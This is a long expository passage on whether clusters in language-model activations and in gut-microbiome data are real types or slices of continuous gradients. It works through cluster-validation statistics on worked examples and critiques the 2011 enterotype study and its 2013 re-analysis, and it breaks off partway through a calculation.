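# Clusters in model activations: real types or slices of continuous gradients, judged against the enterotype debate

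## What separates a type from a slice of a gradient

Cluster analysis sorts objects into groups whose members resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. However, an algorithm set to find three groups will return three, whether or not the data contain any. Microbiologists have argued over a case of this problem since 2011, when a research team proposed that the bacterial communities of the human gut fall into three types, called enterotypes, each named after its dominant genus. According to Cheng and Ning (2019), in *Stereotypes About Enterotype*, if the types are discrete, there should be a gap between groups when people are ordered by the ratio of two of these genera, *Bacteroides* and *Prevotella*. They report that the ratio is continuous in most cases.

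Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside AI models, faces a similar question. A language model handles text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Researchers collect many activations and sort them into clusters, break them down into features, or average them into a profile of some character the model is playing. Any of these units might be a type, meaning a cluster that marks a real division with few cases in between. It might also be a slice of a gradient, meaning part of a continuous range that the algorithm had to cut somewhere, so that two nearly identical activations on either side of the cut get different labels. The analogy with the gut is one of method. Both fields run much the same algorithms on points in high-dimensional space and share the weaknesses of those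 algorithms, but facts about bacteria are not evidence about language models.

### Three pictures of structure

Data can have several kinds of structure, so asking only whether there are clusters is too coarse. *Absence of enterotypes in the human gut microbiomes* (Bulygin, Shatov and colleagues, 2023) describes three cases. In the first, the groups are separated and no points lie between them, as with human blood groups. In the second, points lie everywhere, but some regions are denser than the background. In the third, points stay close to a line or a bent sheet inside the larger space and spread along it without crowding anywhere.

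The continuous surface is the hard case because it has real, often strong structure but no types. Points with hundreds of coordinates that lie close to a curve are far from random, so showing that data are not a shapeless blob does not show that they fall into types. Density peaks are a matter of degree, since the density between two peaks can fall almost to zero or barely dip. "Enterotypes of the human gut microbiome" (2011) described enterotypes only as densely populated areas, with less sharp borders than those of blood groups.

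### How algorithms form clusters

Every method needs a distance metric, the rule for measuring how far apart two points are, and the analyst chooses it before clustering. For activations, analysts usually choose Euclidean distance or the angle between vectors. Gut samples are lists of proportions, so microbiologists use measures built for comparing proportions.

The best-known algorithm is k-means. The analyst picks a number of clusters $k$, and the algorithm looks for $k$ centres $c_1,\dots,c_k$ that make the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre as small as possible:

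$$Q(c_1,\dots,c_k)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\lVert x_i-c_j\rVert^2 .$$

K-means starts from some initial centres and repeats two steps, which von Luxburg (2010) describes in *Clustering stability*, a survey of the theory. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the mean of its assigned points, until nothing changes. It can stop at a solution that is only locally best, so different starting centres may give different clusters.

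Partitioning around medoids, or PAM, replaces the means with actual data points. It selects $k$ representative points that minimise the total distance from every point to its nearest representative. PAM is popular for gut data because it needs only a table of pairwise distances and so works with any metric. Both methods favour roughly round clusters, and both have the weakness that they "always come up with k groups, whatever the data are like" (Rousseeuw, 1987, *Silhouettes*).

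Density-based clustering instead defines a cluster as a dense region surrounded by sparse ones. In the simplest version, the analyst sets a radius and a minimum count, and a point with at least that many neighbours within the radius is a core point. The method links core points that lie within the radius of one another into chains. Each chain, together with any other points within the radius of its core points, is a cluster. The method treats the remaining points as noise. HDBSCAN, the variant that Bulygin and colleagues used, repeats this over all radii and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of them. The analyst doesn't have to choose $k$, and clusters may have any shape. However, the method has to estimate density, which requires a great many points once the space has more than a few dimensions.

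### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Much of the recent work on activations uses a tool that looks like clustering and differs from it in an important way. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard equations. An activation $h$ with $d$ numbers goes into the encoder, which multiplies it by a matrix, adds an offset and applies a function $\sigma$ that leaves most entries at zero:

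$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}).$$

The result $z$ is the sparse code. It has one entry for each of the $F$ items in the dictionary, and $F$ is usually much larger than $d$. The decoder turns the code back into an activation:

$$\hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one learned direction, and this direction, together with the strength at which it fires, is a feature. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce the loss

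$$\mathcal L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}(z),$$

where the squared term measures the error of the reconstruction and the other term, with weight $\alpha$, penalises codes that use too many features. In the original design $\sigma$ sets negative entries to zero and the penalty is the sum of the strengths. A later design, TopK, keeps only the $K$ largest entries, which fixes the sparsity directly.

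An SAE describes each activation as a combination of features, each with its own strength, rather than assigning it to a single cluster. In the main experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, on the language model GPT-2, the SAE has a dictionary of 16,384 features and uses 64 of them for each activation. A partition is the special case in which exactly one feature is active, always at strength 1. The reconstruction is then the nearest cluster centre, and the reconstruction error is the quantity that k-means minimises.

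For SAEs, we can instead ask whether the same directions reappear when something incidental changes, such as the seed (the random number that sets the starting weights for training). We can also ask whether a feature's strength jumps from off to on or rises smoothly. The zeros in the code cannot settle this, because the TopK rule produces them for any data, and because an SAE may cover one continuous curve with several features that are each active on one stretch of it, which researchers call tiling.

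### Three scores for a partition

Once an algorithm has produced clusters, analysts usually grade the result, and three scores recur throughout the enterotype debate.

The silhouette index comes from Rousseeuw. For a point $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster. Compute its average distance to the members of each other cluster as well, and let $b(i)$ be the smallest of those. Then

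$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}} .$$

A silhouette value near 1 means that a point is much closer to its own cluster than to the next nearest one. A value near 0 means that it lies between two clusters, and a negative value means that it would fit better in another cluster. The mean over all points measures how well the whole partition separates the data. *A Guide to Enterotypes across the Human Body* (Koren, Knights and colleagues, 2013) used 0.5 as the threshold for moderate clustering and 0.75 for strong clustering.

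The Calinski-Harabasz index compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them:

$$CH(k)=\frac{B(k)/(k-1)}{W(k)/(n-k)} ,$$

where $B(k)$ is the between-cluster sum of squares, $W(k)$ the within-cluster sum of squares and $n$ the number of points. Analysts compute it for several values of $k$ and take the largest. No threshold exists, and at $k=1$ the formula divides by zero, so the index can never return the answer "one group".

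Prediction strength asks whether clusters carry over to fresh data. Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, split the data into a training half and a test half and cluster each into $k$ groups. For every pair of points that share a test cluster, they check whether the training centres would also put the two together. With $A_{kj}$ for the $j$-th test cluster and $n_{kj}$ for its size,

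$$ps(k)=\min_{1\le j\le k}\;\frac{1}{n_{kj}(n_{kj}-1)}\sum_{i\neq i'\in A_{kj}}D_{ii'} ,$$

where $D_{ii'}$ is 1 if the training centres put $i$ and $i'$ in the same cluster and 0 if they do not. The minimum means that the worst cluster sets the score. Tibshirani and Walther recommend the largest $k$ whose prediction strength stays above a threshold between 0.8 and 0.9; Koren and colleagues required 0.90.

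Koren and colleagues call the Calinski-Harabasz index a relative measure, because it ranks values of $k$ on the assumption that clusters exist. They call prediction strength and the silhouette index absolute measures, because each has a fixed scale on which a score can be low for every $k$. The distinction is useful, but absolute measures can still mislead. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) points out that indices based on within-cluster and between-cluster distances assume something in advance about the geometry of clusters. Rousseeuw also warned that a single outlier can produce a high silhouette score. If seven points coincide and an eighth lies far away, the mean silhouette is 0.88.

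### A line with no types on it

A small example shows how far these scores can go wrong. If $n$ points are spread evenly on a line from 0 to 1, no stretch of the line is more crowded than any other, so there are no types. K-means with $k=2$ still divides the points into two groups. If the current cut is at $c$, the two means are $c/2$ and $(1+c)/2$, and the next cut falls halfway between them, at $\tfrac14+\tfrac{c}{2}$. A start at 0.2 leads to 0.35, then 0.425, then 0.4625. Each round halves the distance to 0.5, so every starting point leads to that cut.

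Points spread evenly over an interval of length $L$ have variance $L^2/12$. A line of length 1 has variance $1/12$, and each half has $1/48$, a quarter as much, so splitting the line into two equal clusters explains 75% of the variance. With $k$ equal pieces, $1/k^2$ of the variance remains within the clusters, so three pieces explain 89% and four explain 94%.

*Silhouette.* By symmetry the left half is enough. A point at $x$ between 0 and $\tfrac12$ has average distance

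$$a(x)=\frac{1}{1/2}\int_0^{1/2}|x-t|\,dt=x^2+\left(\tfrac12-x\right)^2$$

to its own half. Its average distance to the other half is just the distance to that half's midpoint, $b(x)=\tfrac34-x$. Since $a(x)\le b(x)$ on this range, $s(x)=1-a(x)/b(x)$. Put $u=\tfrac34-x$, and the ratio becomes $a/b=2u-2+\tfrac{5}{8u}$. The mean silhouette is then

$$1-2\int_{1/4}^{3/4}\left(2u-2+\frac{5}{8u}\right)du=2-\frac54\ln 3\approx 0.63 .$$

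That is well above the 0.5 threshold, but the mean hides the variation between points. The value of $s(x)$ is 0.67 at the end of the line, rises to about 0.76 near $x=0.19$, and then falls to exactly 0 at the cut. About 19% of the points score below 0.5. Rousseeuw designed the silhouette as a plot of all these values to show this variation, but papers tend to report the average.

*Calinski-Harabasz.* Since $W(k)$ is $1/k^2$ of the total, $B(k)/W(k)=k^2-1$, and

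$$CH(k)\approx\frac{(k^2-1)(n-k)}{k-1}=(k+1)(n-k) .$$

With 100 points, this gives 294, 388 and 480 for two, three and four clusters. The index keeps rising while $k$ is small relative to $n$, so an analyst will report the largest number of clusters they try, such as 10 if they try 2 to 10.

*Prediction strength.* Suppose the points are random draws, with $n$ in each half of the data. The cuts in the two halves will differ by a small distance $\delta$. One test cluster then lies wholly on one side of the training cut, while the other has a fraction $\varepsilon\approx2\delta$ of its points on the other side. The share of pairs in that second cluster that stay together, which sets the prediction strength, is $(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2$, or roughly $1-4\delta$. Sampling error moves the two means, and the cut moves with them. Because each round of k-means keeps half of the cut's displacement,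 the final cut has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{12n}$, and the average gap between two independent cuts is about $0.33/\sqrt n$. The prediction strength of this false division therefore rises with more data, from about 0.84 with 50 points in each half to 0.96 with 1,000 and 0.99 with 10,000.

The cut at 0.5 is the best way to summarise the line by two numbers, so every sample large enough to locate the middle of the line will find it. Von Luxburg states the general result for an ideal k-means that always finds the best solution. In large samples, its clusters are perfectly stable whenever the objective has a single best solution and unstable when it has several, regardless of whether $k$ matches the number of real groups. Von Luxburg calls this "distressing", but adds that it is essentially an artefact of the ideal algorithm and does not hold for the real one, which gets stuck in different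 places on different runs when it has too many centres for well-separated clusters. On the line with $k=2$, however, every start leads to the same cut, so the real algorithm is stable too. Tibshirani and Walther describe a related limit. A clustering can put together two points that belong apart, an error they liken to bias, or separate two that belong together, which they liken to variance. Since the true groups are unknown, they use the clusters of the test half in their place. In their example this gave a reasonable estimate of the variance but a poor one of the bias, so they kept only the variance, and prediction strength is one minus that estimate. On the line the estimate of the variance fails too, because both halves make the same false split and almost no pair counts as an error.

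Prediction strength nonetheless did very well on cluster-free data in Tibshirani and Walther's own test. They scattered 200 points evenly through a ten-dimensional cube and repeated this 50 times. Prediction strength gave one cluster every time, while the Calinski-Harabasz index gave two, the smallest number it can give. A cut through the middle of one coordinate removes 75% of that coordinate's variance but only 7.5% of the total, so further clusters help little, and the index falls from about 16 at $k=2$ to about 12.5 at $k=3$. Prediction strength succeeds because ten cuts are equally good. The training half and the test half are mostly cut along different coordinates, and then only half the pairs of points in a cluster stay together. If the cube is stretched along one axis, however, a single cut becomes the best, and both halves will be cut there given enough data. Von Luxburg remarks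 that natural data are rarely perfectly symmetric. The success in the cube is therefore little reason to trust prediction strength on data with one dominant direction of variation, such as a gradient.

Another of their simulations resembles the line example. It has two groups far apart, each a long, thin streak of 100 points spread evenly along a diagonal with a little noise, so the correct number of clusters is two. The Calinski-Harabasz index chose eight, nine or ten in all 50 runs. Prediction strength with k-means chose two in 27 runs and four, the number you get by cutting each streak in half, in 19.

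If the same 100 points were instead squeezed into the outer quarters of the line, from 0 to 0.25 and from 0.75 to 1, the middle half would be empty and the data would contain two types.

| | Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Middle half empty |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, $k=2$ | 75% | 96% |
| Mean silhouette, $k=2$ | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Lowest silhouette of any point | 0 | 0.80 |
| Calinski-Harabasz, $k=2,3,4$ | 294, 388, 480 | 2,646, 2,124, 3,552 |
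| Prediction strength, $k=2$, large samples | close to 1 | 1 |

The silhouette ranks the two cases correctly, and a strict threshold of 0.75 would separate them. In large samples, prediction strength barely distinguishes them, and the Calinski-Harabasz index scores four clusters higher than two even when there are two. A partition can be stable, score well and summarise the data efficiently without matching any division in nature.

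### Tests for a real division

The two columns of that table differ in whether the middle is empty, so the most direct test is to count how many points lie near the boundary between two clusters, compared with the regions on either side. Stability carries some of this information, though few people extract it. Von Luxburg reports that instability, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, converges to a limit that depends on how many points lie along the boundary. The limit is zero if the boundary runs through empty space. On the evenly spread line, the shortfall from perfect prediction strength is about $1.3/\sqrt n$, which shrinks as the sample grows but never reaches zero. When the middle half of the line is empty, there is no shortfall because no point is close enough to the cut to change sides. The rate at which a score approaches 1 is therefore more informative than the score itself.

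A second approach compares the data with cluster-free data of the same spread. Its standard form is the gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, introduced. Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011), in *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, set out the steps. Cluster the real data for each $k$ and record the within-cluster dispersion $W_k$. Generate $B$ reference sets, usually by scattering points evenly over the range of the real data, cluster them in the same way and record their dispersions $W_k^*$. Then compute

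$$\mathrm{Gap}(k)=E^*[\log W_k^*]-\log W_k$$

and take the smallest $k$ for which $\mathrm{Gap}(k)$ exceeds $\mathrm{Gap}(k+1)-s_{k+1}$, where $s_{k+1}$ allows for simulation error. Unlike the Calinski-Harabasz index, this procedure can return 1.

The real and reference data have the same distribution on the evenly spread line, so the gap is about zero for every $k$ and the rule stops at one cluster. When the middle half of the line is empty, $\mathrm{Gap}(1)=-0.56$, $\mathrm{Gap}(2)=\ln 4\approx1.39$ and $\mathrm{Gap}(3)\approx1.05$, so the rule stops at two. In the ten-dimensional cube, the gap statistic chose one cluster in 49 or 50 of the 50 runs, depending on the version.

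The result depends heavily on the reference data, though. Splitting a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in half explains about 64% of its variance, compared with 75% for the evenly spread line. The line therefore appears to cluster better than chance if the reference is Gaussian instead of even. SigClust, which Pérez-Reche (2026) lists among the alternatives in *The elbow statistic*, has the same problem because it tests whether a two-way split is stronger than a single Gaussian would give. Given enough points, it would correctly reject the Gaussian for the evenly spread line, but that would not be evidence of two types.

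Curved gradients are a harder problem for the gap statistic. Pérez-Reche shows that for points spread evenly through $D$ dimensions, the part of the within-cluster dispersion that depends on $k$ falls as $k^{-2/D}$ when $k$ is large. At $D=1$ this is the $1/k^2$ of the line. If the data lie along a curve that bends through three dimensions and the reference points fill a three-dimensional box, the dispersion of the data falls as $k^{-2}$ but that of the reference falls only as $k^{-2/3}$. The gap then grows with every added cluster, and the statistic splits one bent gradient into many groups. The known remedy for straight streaks is to align the reference box with the main axes of the data, which raised the gap statistic's correct answers from 0 to 50 out of 50 in the simulation with two distant streaks. This does not work for curved gradients, because a box does not fit a curve however it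 is rotated.

Mohajer and colleagues describe further problems with the gap statistic. Earlier authors had found that it tends to overestimate the number of clusters and struggles with clusters of different densities. Mohajer and colleagues show that it also misses small groups. With two Gaussian clusters five standard deviations apart, it found both only when the larger had fewer than six times as many points as the smaller. In a simulation with 100 dimensions, where all distances become nearly alike, the gap kept rising and gave no answer. Both problems could affect activations, which typically have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and an interesting state of a model may well be rare.

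The dip test checks whether a distribution has more than one peak. In *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, Hartigan and Hartigan (1985) start from the sample's cumulative curve, which gives the share of points at or below each value. They then find the single-peaked distribution whose cumulative curve is closest to the sample's. The dip is the largest difference between the two curves. For the evenly spread line, the dip shrinks to zero as points are added, since an even spread counts as single-peaked. With the middle half of the line empty, the dip is one-sixth.

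To judge whether a dip is larger than chance would produce, Hartigan and Hartigan compare it with dips in samples from a uniform distribution, because in large samples this is the single-peaked distribution most easily mistaken for one with several peaks. It is also the example on which the silhouette and prediction strength give misleading results. R Documentation's *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality*, the manual page for a common software version, states that the null hypothesis is one peak and that a small p-value is evidence of at least two.

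The test takes a single list of numbers, so an analyst must first reduce each activation or gut sample to one coordinate. For a curved gradient, the natural coordinate is position along the curve. An analyst could instead project the data onto the line joining two cluster centres, but k-means separates the clusters along that direction, and with few points in many dimensions the projections can separate even when the data have no groups. Choosing the direction using one half of the data and testing it on the other half avoids this problem.

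A single peak can have more than one cause. Two bell-shaped populations of equal size and spread merge into one peak when their centres are within two standard deviations of each other. Tibshirani and Walther simulated four such populations at the corners of a square, 2.5 standard deviations on a side, and the gap statistic indicated one cluster in 49 or 50 of 50 runs. The test missed four real sources, but they were not types in the sense of having few cases in between. For two equal populations whose centres are two standard deviations apart, even the best possible boundary puts about 16% of the points on the wrong side.

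## The three gut types proposed in 2011

Arumugam, Raes and colleagues (2011) proposed in *Enterotypes of the human gut microbiome* that human guts come in three types. They wanted to know whether gut communities vary along a continuum or cluster around a few compositions. They sequenced the DNA in stool samples from 22 people in Denmark, France, Italy and Spain, chosen for diversity, and added published data from 13 Japanese and four American people. This gave them 39 metagenomes, each consisting of all the DNA recovered from one sample, whichever organism it came from. They first identified the three types in 33 of these.

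### From 39 samples to three clusters

The team dropped six samples before clustering. Four came from Japanese infants, whose gut communities are unstable and unlike those of adults. The other two, from Americans, had very few Bacteroidetes, the larger group that includes *Bacteroides* and *Prevotella*, and the team suspected a technical fault. These reasons are sensible, but a few samples matter a lot in a set this small. RPubs' *Re-analyzing the enterotype dataset*, whose code is public, restored the six along with two further Danish samples, and the same procedure then favoured four or five clusters. An extra cluster is unsurprising, since four of the restored samples came from infants.

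To describe each community, Arumugam and colleagues matched its DNA fragments to 1,511 reference genomes and added up the share of each genus. On average they could assign only 52.8% of the fragments to a genus, and the figure ranged from 22% to 80.5% between samples. They then measured how far apart two samples were with the Jensen-Shannon distance. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the shares of genus $i$ in the two samples and $m_i$ is the average of the two, the distance is

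$$D(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac12\sum_i a_i\log\frac{a_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i b_i\log\frac{b_i}{m_i}} .$$

Abundant genera contribute most to this distance. Before the square root is taken, a genus that makes up 30% of one community and 10% of another adds 100 times as much as a genus at 0.3% and 0.1%. *Bacteroides* was both the most abundant genus and the most variable, so it strongly affects the distance between almost any two people.

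The team grouped the samples using partitioning around medoids (PAM). The Calinski-Harabasz index, which cannot be calculated for a single cluster, was highest for three clusters. Eight samples fell into enterotype 1, with high levels of *Bacteroides*, and six into enterotype 2, with high levels of *Prevotella*. The remaining 19 formed enterotype 3, which the team identified by *Ruminococcus*, although that genus hardly dominates the community. In the published abundance plots, its scale runs to about 6%, compared with about 50% for *Bacteroides* and 30% for *Prevotella*.

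*The main Figure from Nature Paper*, a worked re-analysis from Stanford, applied the gap statistic to 32 of these samples. This method can return a single cluster, and here it returned one. Three clusters had the largest gap, 0.34 compared with 0.31 for one, but the difference is only about half the simulation error. With so few samples, this is weak evidence that the data form a single group, but it does mean that they don't require three.

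### The between-class plot

The main figure of the 2011 paper plots the samples as dots on two axes, with a coloured ellipse over each enterotype. Each ellipse covers 67% of its cluster's samples, so two ellipses can be separate even when the outer samples of their clusters overlap. The choice of axes affects how separate the clusters look more than the ellipses do.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which all the samples vary most, without using cluster labels. Arumugam and colleagues used a between-class analysis, which takes the average profile of each labeled cluster, finds the directions that spread these averages furthest apart, and plots every sample along them. Three averages lie in a plane, so two axes capture all the differences between them, but they leave out most of the variation within clusters, which can run in other directions.

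Between-groups principal components analysis can show separate groups in random data. Bookstein (2019), in *Pathologies of Between-Groups Principal Components Analysis in Geometric Morphometrics*, simulated 30 cases with 300 independent random measurements each and labelled the first ten group 1, the next ten group 2 and the last ten group 3. The plot showed three cleanly separated groups, and so did each of a dozen repeats.

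If each measurement has variance 1, the average of ten cases has variance 1/10. The squared distance between two such averages is then about $300\times\tfrac{2}{10}=60$, so the distance is about 7.7. The cases in one group have a standard deviation of only about 1 along either axis of the plot, so the groups look tight and far apart. In the full space of 300 measurements, two cases are about 24.5 apart whether they come from the same group or different groups.

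The gut data, with 33 samples and several hundred genera, are similar in size to Bookstein's noise but differ from it in two ways. First, genera vary together, and Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019), in *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, found that correlation between variables weakens the illusion without removing it. Second, Bookstein labelled the cases arbitrarily, whereas PAM grouped similar gut samples, so the plot exaggerates a separation that PAM was designed to find. Bookstein also found that the plot tends to place groups with fewer than about ten members at the far end of an axis, and enterotypes 1 and 2 had eight and six members.

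The original team, Arumugam, Raes and colleagues, acknowledged in a 2014 *Addendum* that the analysis is supervised, because it uses the outcome of the clustering, and that the caption should not have implied that it merely displays PCA. *Enterotyping*, a tutorial from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), where several of the team worked, now recommends principal coordinates analysis, which places the samples using only the distances between them. *Overcoming the Spurious Groups Problem in Between-Group PCA* presents significance tests and cross-validation tools for the software package that drew the 2011 figure. These tools guard against groups made of noise, but they cannot rule out slices of a gradient, because the averages of two slices really do differ.

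### Other people and other measurements

Arumugam and colleagues repeated the analysis on two larger published datasets. One covered 154 Americans from a study of lean and obese twins, which had also supplied two of the 33 original samples. This dataset contained sequences of a single marker gene, 16S. The other covered 85 Danes and contained short reads of all the DNA in each sample. Three clusters again gave the best fit in both.

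*Bacteroides* and *Prevotella* again drove two of the clusters, but the third changed. Its main driver was the genus *Blautia* in the American data and a set of unclassified Lachnospiraceae, a family of bacteria, in the Danish data. Both belong to the same order as *Ruminococcus*, Clostridiales. The team's explanations included differences in reference data, the behaviour of short reads and the unsettled classification of these bacteria. They also suggested that the third enterotype might contain subgroups that only a much larger sample could reveal. Another possibility is that it only collected the people with little *Bacteroides* and little *Prevotella*, and was never a type.

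The repetition makes it unlikely that the roles of *Bacteroides* and *Prevotella* are an accident of 33 samples or of one sequencing method. A separate measurement on a DNA array also reproduced the three genera in 22 of the European samples. However, a gradient from *Bacteroides*-rich to *Prevotella*-rich communities would reappear in new samples just as reliably, and the index would divide it into clusters each time. The plots give some reason to suspect a gradient. Gorvitovskaia, Holmes and Huse (2016), in *Interpreting Prevotella and Bacteroides as biomarkers of diet and lifestyle*, noted that only one of the three datasets clearly separated the *Bacteroides* samples from the Clostridiales samples. In the other two, the points overlapped as they would along a gradient, even though the plotting method favours separation.

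Arumugam and colleagues also clustered the 33 samples by what the bacterial genes do. They sorted the genes into orthologous groups, families of related genes that usually share a function, and compared the abundance of each family across samples. Five samples changed cluster and 28 stayed. Randomly shuffling the labels while keeping the cluster sizes would give only about 14 matches on average, so the agreement is strong. But the two clusterings are not fully independent, because both profiles come from the same DNA and the genes in a sample depend on which bacteria are there. Two people with similar bacteria will therefore have similar bacterial genes whether or not types exist.

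The five samples that moved are also 15% of the total, a large share if few people fall between types. One, from Spain, was in enterotype 2 based on its genera, but its genes resembled those of enterotype 1. It had unusually many genes from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and the team thought a burst of these viruses might explain the mismatch.

### Comparison with randomised profiles

The team made two statistical arguments that the clusters were robust. The first was that the real clusters had a higher silhouette score than clusters in randomised data. Their absolute score was low, roughly 0.2 in the RPubs re-analysis, but the argument relies on the comparison.

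The strength of the test depends on how the random data were generated. According to the manual page for *test.biotypes* (Tap, 2021), a function in software by a member of the original team, the test is meant to determine whether samples are spread continuously or gather around a few centres. The companion function, *ecosimulator* (Tap, 2021), generates the continuous data for comparison. It draws the values for each genus separately, from a uniform, Gaussian or log-normal distribution that matches the range or the mean and spread of that genus in the real data. It then rescales each simulated sample so that the shares sum to 1.

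Apart from that rescaling, a simulated person's level of *Prevotella* is independent of their level of *Bacteroides*. The test therefore compares real communities, in which genera vary together, with artificial ones in which they don't. A gradient with no types would also score higher than its randomised version. If ten genera change in step along one evenly spread gradient, five rising and five falling, the samples lie on a straight line, and cutting it in two gives the mean silhouette of 0.63 found earlier. If each genus is instead drawn separately over the same range, the points fill a ten-dimensional cube, and the best cut through it has a mean silhouette of only about 0.07, leaving aside the rescaling.

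Arumugam and colleagues concluded from this test that interactions between co-occurring genera may play a role. That fairly modest conclusion follows from the result. EMBL's tutorial also acknowledges that a significant result could come from a poorly chosen model for the random data. The test would have been more informative if the simulated samples had kept the correlations between genera and lacked only the clusters.

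### Classifiers trained on the cluster labels

For the second argument, the team trained decision trees to predict a sample's enterotype from its genera. A decision tree sorts samples by a series of checks, such as whether *Prevotella* exceeds a certain level. On samples held out of training, the trees did considerably better than trees trained on clusters from randomised profiles. The team concluded from the two tests that larger cohorts would show the enterotypes too.

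The labels were computed from the same genera that the tree uses to predict them. PAM gives each sample the label of the nearest representative sample, so a fixed rule determines the label from the sample's profile, and the tree only has to approximate that rule. Success on held-out samples shows that the rule is easy to learn, but not whether the boundaries between types fall in gaps in the data or in regions where samples are dense.

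Suppose an analyst cuts the evenly spread line into three equal slices and trains a decision tree on 32 labelled points. The tree places each threshold halfway between the nearest points on either side of a cut. On average, each threshold misses the cut by $1/(2n)$ of the line's length, so with two cuts and $n=32$, the tree mislabels about 3% of new points. Its 97% accuracy would look like excellent evidence for three types, even though the line has no distinct types.

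Randomised profiles are a poor baseline here too, because they score lower for lacking the correlations between genera. When genera vary together, one or two of them are enough to place a sample in its cluster. Randomising makes hundreds of genera vary independently, so cluster membership usually depends on many at once, and a decision tree can't learn such a rule from 33 samples.

A more informative test would check whether something not used in the clustering, such as a disease or a response to a drug, changes abruptly at the boundary. Arumugam and colleagues compared the enterotypes with nationality, sex, age and body mass index and found almost no association, except that enterotype 1 was more common among the Japanese. The clusters also differed in genes for making vitamins, with more for biotin in enterotype 1 and more for thiamine in enterotype 2. But such differences could appear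 wherever the line was drawn between *Bacteroides*-rich and *Prevotella*-rich communities.

### Dense regions, blood groups and medicine

In the body of the paper, Arumugam and colleagues defined enterotypes as densely populated areas with softer borders than blood groups, which allows for people in between. They expected later work to refine the three types, and they warned that stool does not represent the whole intestine. In the abstract they went further, concluding that variation is "generally stratified, not continuous". Dense areas can exist within a continuous spread, so their definition does not support that contrast. Neither robustness test measured how many people fall between the clusters. In the 2014 addendum, the team wrote that enterotypes should not be seen as discrete clusters.

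The types appealed to medicine because a doctor can act on one of three types more easily than on a list of several hundred bacterial proportions. The paper raised the possibility that people with different enterotypes respond differently to diet or drugs. In *Methodology and Ontology in Microbiome Research*, a philosophical study of the field, Huss (2014) connects this appeal to a "translational imperative", the pressure on publicly funded biologists to produce results that can become treatments. Huss also warns against reification, or treating a statistical construct as if it were a physical thing.

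The publicity largely omitted the caution about blood groups. *People Fall Into Three Categories of gut Microbiota* (2011), a press release from two Belgian institutions, VIB and Vrije Universiteit Brussel, called the types "clearly distinguishable" and "comparable to blood types". In it, Jeroen Raes, one of the paper's lead authors, suggested that doctors could set treatments and doses by gut type. EMBL's *What's your gut type?* raised the possibility of hospitals asking patients for their gut type along with their blood group, and Wageningen University's *Humans shown to have intestinal bacteria groups as well as blood groups* (2011) put the comparison in its headline.

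Zimmer (2011) opened a New York Times article with the discovery of blood types, then wrote, "Blood type, meet bug type." Zimmer also wrote that medical uses were far off, and reported a caveat from Peer Bork, who led the research, that all the subjects came from industrial nations and ate similar foods. Bork was more confident about the clusters, and told Zimmer that many different ways of analyzing the data produced the same three. The Stanford re-analysis counted about 205 million possible ways, based on combinations of data transformation, excluded samples, distance measure, clustering method and other choices, and nobody has tried more than a tiny fraction of them.

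Blood groups guide transfusions because a person's red cells either carry a given antigen or lack it. If gut communities form a gradient, dosing by enterotype would treat two patients with nearly identical bacteria differently when they fell on opposite sides of the cutoff between types. The measured level of *Bacteroides* or *Prevotella* would then be a better guide to dosing than the enterotype.

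## The 2013 re-analysis of gut and other body sites

The 2011 case for three gut types rested on one distance measure, one clustering algorithm and one score for choosing the number of clusters. Koren and colleagues systematically varied such choices and recorded when clusters appeared. They also studied other body sites, and used the word "enterotype" for a proposed community type at any site.

Koren and colleagues took most of their data from the Human Microbiome Project (HMP), an American programme that sampled healthy adults at many body sites. Its survey of the 16S marker gene was about twice the size of all similar published data combined. They added 16S data from 16 other studies. To compare 16S with sequencing of all the DNA in a sample, they used about 700 HMP samples and 124 stool samples from MetaHIT, a European consortium. They used the same clustering algorithm as the 2011 study,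 partitioning around medoids, throughout.

In 16S work, analysts put nearly identical sequences into groups and count the groups. Sequences that are 97% identical stand in for a species, and those that are 95% identical for a genus. Analysts can form the groups by comparing sequences with one another or by matching each one to a reference database. Koren and colleagues tested this choice and six others, and rated how much each affected the outcome.

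| Factor | Options compared | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Distance metric | Jensen-Shannon divergence, its square root, Bray-Curtis, weighted UniFrac, unweighted UniFrac | Strong |
| Cluster score | Prediction strength, silhouette index, Calinski-Harabasz index | Strong |
| Taxonomic level | Genus, species | Strong |
| Region of the 16S gene | V1–V3, V3–V5 | Moderate |
| Type of sequencing | 16S gene, all DNA | Weak |
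| Grouping of sequences | With one another, against a reference database | Weak |
| Sequences per sample | 1,000, 2,000 | None |

### A control with four planted clusters

Koren and colleagues first tested the three scores on artificial data with known clusters. They generated 100 communities of 3,000 sequences each, spread over 500 mock species. They drew 2,700 of each community's sequences from an abundance distribution shared by all the communities, and the other 300 from one of four different distributions. The data therefore contained four clusters that differed in only a tenth of their composition.

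Prediction strength gave strong support for four clusters with all three distance metrics. The silhouette index gave no support with two of the metrics and only weak support for three to five clusters with the third. The Calinski-Harabasz index pointed to four clusters with one of the three metrics.

A rough calculation shows why the silhouette index did so badly. The Bray-Curtis distance between two communities is half the sum of the absolute differences between their proportions:

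$$D_{BC}(a,b)=\frac12\sum_i|a_i-b_i| .$$

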